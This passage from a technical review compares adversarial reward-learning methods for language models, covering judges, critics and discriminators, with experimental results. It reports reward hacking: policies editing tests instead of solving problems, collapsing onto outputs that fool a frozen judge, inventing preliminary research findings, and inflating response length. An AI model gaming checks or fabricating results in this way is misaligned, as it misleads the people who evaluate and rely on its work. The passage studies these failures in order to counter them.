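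The judge's scores fit this account. Larger judges' scores correlated more strongly with small errors. On multiplication, the scores still tracked the size of the error when the judge's accuracy had fallen close to 50 per cent. On Countdown-Code, its accuracy stayed higher, perhaps because a problem can have several correct solutions and the policy tended to produce different ones than GPT-5.5 did. If so, the judge would be giving correct answers lower rewards because they differed from the references.

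In Countdown-Code, the policy can also cheat by editing the test instead of solving the problem. Bou and colleagues saw little of this. Their judge is told whether the test has changed, and no reference solution changes it, so the judge can easily learn to penalise such edits. *Right in the Right Way* had found more cheating, but in a setup that first trained the model on examples of it.

### A judge that stops learning

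The next experiment used a task with no correct answers. An 8-billion-parameter policy received the same instruction every time, to write a plausible abstract for a research paper. The instruction did not mention that all 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. The policy trained alongside a 14-billion-parameter judge and shifted almost entirely to biomedical topics. The diversity of its abstracts fell at first, then returned to roughly its starting level.

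For comparison, Bou and colleagues trained the same policy against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge compared a generated abstract with a real one, and the policy received a reward of 1 if the judge picked the generated one as real. The reward rose steadily while the abstracts became more alike. At the end, 125 of 128 were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Their wording varied, but the subject was not biomedical, even though the judge's prompt named the right field.

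A fixed reward allows this because repeating the highest-scoring output never lowers its score. A discriminator trained alongside the policy would soon lower it. Suppose one real abstract in 1,000 is about oysters, while 125 of 128 generated abstracts are. The optimal discriminator output D for an oyster abstract would then be 0.001/(0.001 + 0.977), or about 0.001, and almost any other biomedical topic would earn a higher reward.

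The experiment does not isolate the effect of freezing the judge, because the fixed judge was also a different model, was not trained on the reference abstracts, compared pairs, and gave rewards of only 0 or 1. A cleaner test would freeze RAL's own judge partway through training and leave everything else unchanged.

### Grant abstracts and human readers

In the largest experiment, a policy with 32 billion parameters wrote abstracts from the titles of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The judge had 235 billion parameters and trained on abstracts of about 20,000 proposals funded in 2026. Human and language-model evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract with the same title and had to pick the generated one. The *fooling rate* is the share of pairs in which they picked the real one instead, so a perfect imitation would score 50 per cent. All the human evaluators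 held or were working towards a PhD in a biomedical field.

| Source of the abstract | Fooling rate, five language models | Fooling rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% ± 8 | 55% ± 9 |
| Same model before training | at most 4% | 44% |
| SFT | 4% ± 4 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% ± 3 | 37% ± 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% ± 3 | 27% ± 8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% ± 3 | 21% ± 7 |

Human readers could not tell RAL's abstracts from real ones, but they also had trouble with the untrained model's, so RAL's gain was 11 points, not much more than the margin of error on its score. The results from the language models are much stronger evidence that training made a difference. The commercial models are a weak comparison because they had only a prompt, while RAL's judge had thousands of real abstracts.

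The policy's reward repeatedly rose when it found a feature that fooled the judge, then fell when the judge learned to recognise that feature. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts also fell and recovered repeatedly, while its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high. Since the judge could still recognise the policy's earlier features, this suggests that the policy kept finding new ones instead of returning to old ones. The fooling rate fluctuated too, and Bou and colleagues list this instability among the method's limitations.

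An abstract can fool a specialist without describing good research. As training continued, the policy increasingly supported its hypotheses with preliminary findings. One abstract that fooled all five language models and most of the human readers reports that a new nanomedicine protected mice from kidney injury. The policy had received only a title, so it must have invented this result. Real abstracts often report preliminary findings, so the policy gains from including some, and the judge cannot check whether they exist. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge as a next step.

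### What each method learns from

Other methods give the discriminator different evidence. The table includes GAD, AIRL-S and *Right in the Right Way* as Bou and colleagues describe them:

| Method | Source of supervision | What the discriminator scores |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | reference answers | one answer at a time |
| RARO | reference answers | an expert's and the policy's answer side by side |
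| R-AIRL | expert reasoning traces and corrupted copies | reasoning, token by token |
| PARED | expert responses | eight features of a response |
| GAD | responses from a stronger teacher model | teacher's and student's responses |
| AIRL-S | reasoning traces filtered for correctness, plus a reward for correct answers | steps of reasoning |
| *Right in the Right Way* | demonstrations and a verifier | one answer at a time |

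RAL's experiments include a test of the reward from *Right in the Right Way*, which multiplies the judge's score by a correctness check. Adding the judge to the check made no clear difference to correctness on multiplication or Countdown-Code, but raised accuracy on SMILES from 0.679 to 0.776. The judge alone, at the same size, reached 0.773 on SMILES.

RARO, R-AIRL and PARED each have published comparisons with SFT. The table gives percentages, and the models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters:

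| Method | Task and model | SFT | Adversarial method | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO | DeepMath, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| RARO | Poetry, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |
| R-AIRL | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| R-AIRL | MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| R-AIRL | MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
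| PARED | HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 79.0 | 72.1, or 85.8 after SFT | – |
| PARED | UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-3B | 56.1 | 71.7, or 66.6 after SFT | – |

The figures for RARO on poetry are the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the human original. For PARED, another language model chose the better response in each comparison, and the figures are the share of decided comparisons that the trained model won against the model it started from. All other figures are accuracies.

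All the results come from the teams that developed the methods. No team compared its method with another team's full method, and the tasks and models differ too much to rank the methods from these tables.

### A critic that compares two answers

In RARO, short for Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization, a single language model plays both policy and critic. The critic receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. On the maths tasks its reward is 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie, so it should choose only when it is more than 55 per cent sure. The policy's reward is 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

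Letting the critic declare a tie keeps the reward steady as the policy improves. When the two answers are equally good, a critic forced to choose picks at random, and the policy's reward jumps between 0 and 1. With the tie available, the policy reliably receives 0.6. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the critic's tie rate settled at about 70 per cent after 150 training steps.

Removing one part of the method at a time lowered accuracy on DeepMath, a set of varied maths problems, with the 1.5-billion model:

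| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

The standard deviations are around 1.9 points, so the small drop from using separate models could be chance. Without reasoning, the critic output a tie every time, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Without the replay buffer, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, until the critic again output only ties. Both versions scored about the same as SFT, which scored 35.7 per cent. RAL's judge worked without reasoning or pairs, so not every design needs them.

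RARO scored lower than training with the verifiable reward on both maths tasks, by 3.3 points on Countdown and 8.7 on DeepMath with the 7-billion model. A likely reason is that its critic is no larger than the policy, since both are the same model. RAL also fell short on multiplication and Countdown-Code when its judge was only as large as the policy. On DeepMath, checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem, so a critic with the same ability as the policy will miss many errors.

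RARO's training steps took 15 to 32 per cent longer than steps with a verifiable reward, and RARO needed more of them. On poetry, the rewards oscillated during training, although the poems improved overall. Cai and colleagues say it remains difficult to extract a stable set of criteria from the critic's written reasons, because the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

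RARO's comparison with SFT has the same weakness as RAL's. The DeepMath dataset includes reasoning traces, but the researchers removed them for every method because RARO cannot use them. With the 7-billion model, SFT on the bare answers lowered accuracy from 44.2 to 42.3 per cent. The comparison therefore shows how the loop performs without traces, but not how it would compare with SFT on good traces.

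### Rewards for reasoning traces

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compares its method, R-AIRL, with SFT, training both on full reasoning traces. The discriminator estimates the probability that each token came from an expert, given the text so far, and the logit of this probability is the reward. Despite the method's name, its discriminator does not subtract log π as AIRL's does.

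The reward model's positive examples are the expert's traces and any policy traces that end in the same answer as the expert's. Its negative examples are the policy's other traces and expert traces with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus. Both classes therefore contain text from both sources, which makes it harder for the reward model to classify traces by style.

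Answer agreement, which Fanconi and colleagues present as an alternative to a verifier, differs little from one on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because a verifier there also compares the final number with a known answer. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 31 per cent on GSM8K without answer agreement and 56 per cent with it. Adding the deliberate errors left accuracy at 56 to 58 per cent but made the reward better at picking out correct answers. In this test, most of the method's benefit to the policy came from a signal very like a verifiable reward.

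The researchers tested three models on three datasets, with rewards on every token, on every fifteenth token or only on the last one. With the best of these options for each model and dataset, R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine cases. It led by 14 to 16 points on GSM8K and by about two points in the other four wins, where the confidence intervals overlapped. Llama did better with SFT on both MMLU-Pro (science and other academic subjects) and MedReason (medicine). A verifiable reward gave the highest accuracy in all nine cases.

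Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4 per cent on GSM8K when every token had a reward, compared with 85.8 per cent when only the last token did. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the gap to the discriminator's errors, which affect the policy more often when every token is scored. In some runs the learned reward rose but accuracy did not.

Scores for individual tokens can still help to find a mistake. In a test on GSM8K, the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct trace and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With scores on every token, the drop was within one token of the error in 48 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 11 to 12 per cent by chance. The paper's headline figure of 86.1 per cent uses a window of seven tokens on either side, for which chance gives 56 per cent. The discriminator had also been trained on the same kinds of errors. The paper gives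 only selected examples as evidence that the scores help to find errors a model makes by itself.

### A reward made of eight features

PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), replaces the judge with a much simpler model, a logistic regression. PARED describes each response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of several topics, and the length. The regression estimates D from these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, and log D is the reward. The title refers to humans, but the imitated experts are the language models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

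The main experiment has two audiences, adults and children, with 2,000 demonstrations and a separate discriminator for each. PARED worked best as a second stage after SFT, where it raised the win rate from 79.0 per cent to 85.8. On its own it reached 72.1 per cent. As a second stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy to prefer the expert's response to its own, reached 82.0 per cent, with a confidence interval that overlapped PARED's. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 73.8 per cent. With Gemma 3-4B, however, maximising that average reached 75.9 per cent, compared with 61.8 for PARED and 50.1 for SFT, so learning how to weigh the features did not always beat a simple average.

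Training went wrong when the researchers fitted the discriminator once, froze it, and trained the policy that had already gone through SFT. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Because the discriminator's features were readable, its coefficients could be used to find the cause. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, the adult discriminator had weights of +2.57 on length and +2.75 on its square. The longer responses therefore gained about 2.4 on the logit for their length alone, leaving aside the products with other features. The discriminator ended up scoring the policy's responses above the expert's in about 92 per cent of comparisons.

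Either of two changes solved the problem. The table gives win rates against the original model for policies that started from SFT:

| Features | Discriminator frozen | Discriminator refitted during training |
|---|---|---|
| With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

This is a cleaner test of freezing than the oyster-abstract one, because the features, policy and discriminator type stay the same. Refitting made a large difference when the policy had an easy way to exploit the reward, and hardly any when it did not. With refitting, responses stayed at around 648 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations.

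PARED is easier to inspect than a judge with billions of parameters, but it is not fully transparent. Eight features, their squares and their pairwise products give 44 weights for each audience, and the effect of one feature depends on the others. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from a 27-billion-parameter model whose workings remain hidden. PARED also cannot detect differences that the features don't capture. If the expert got the facts right and the policy got them wrong, PARED could detect this only to the extent that it changed the helpfulness score.

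Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that a single language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the responses, so some of the gain may reflect its bias toward a certain style or length. Their confidence intervals also don't account for variation between training runs.

### Using the learned reward to choose between answers

A learned reward can also improve a finished policy's results without more training, by picking one of several answers the policy writes. RARO uses a knockout tournament in which the critic compares two answers at a time and takes a majority of four votes. Choosing from 16 answers requires 15 comparisons and 60 calls to the critic. On DeepMath, the tournament raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. On Countdown, a tournament raised accuracy from 54.4 to 75.0 per cent. A model trained on the verifiable reward reached 71.0 per cent with the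 same selection method.

An unrestricted discriminator should become useless for this purpose once the policy matches the expert. RARO's critic remained useful, presumably because the policy was still far from the expert. R-AIRL avoids the problem because its labels depend on the answer as well as the source.

Picking the trace with the highest R-AIRL reward out of 16 improved accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and reward spacing. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the failed GSM8K run, which had scored 38.4 per cent and still ended up far below the successful one. The best models gained about three points on the same dataset. R-AIRL's reward models also improved accuracy in all 18 combinations where they chose between answers from a different model, by as much as 13 points. Most of these combinations used a dataset the reward model had not trained on.

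PARED's reward was less useful for choosing between responses. The response chosen with it from a set of 16 beat a randomly chosen one in 58.2 per cent of decided comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no benefit. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 responses were too alike for the choice to matter much. A discriminator can also be good at telling an expert from a policy without being much use for ranking the policy's own responses.

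A frozen reward can be safe for choosing between a policy's answers and still fail when used to train the policy. Selection only picks from answers the policy would write anyway, whereas training can move the policy towards responses unlike any the discriminator has learned from. In PARED, for example, the policy moved towards longer and longer responses.

For questions with short answers, a simple alternative that needs no reward model is majority voting, which takes the most common answer. In Fanconi and colleagues' tests, the learned reward did better than majority voting when there were only a few answers to choose from, and majority voting improved as the number grew. Weighting each vote by its reward worked best overall.
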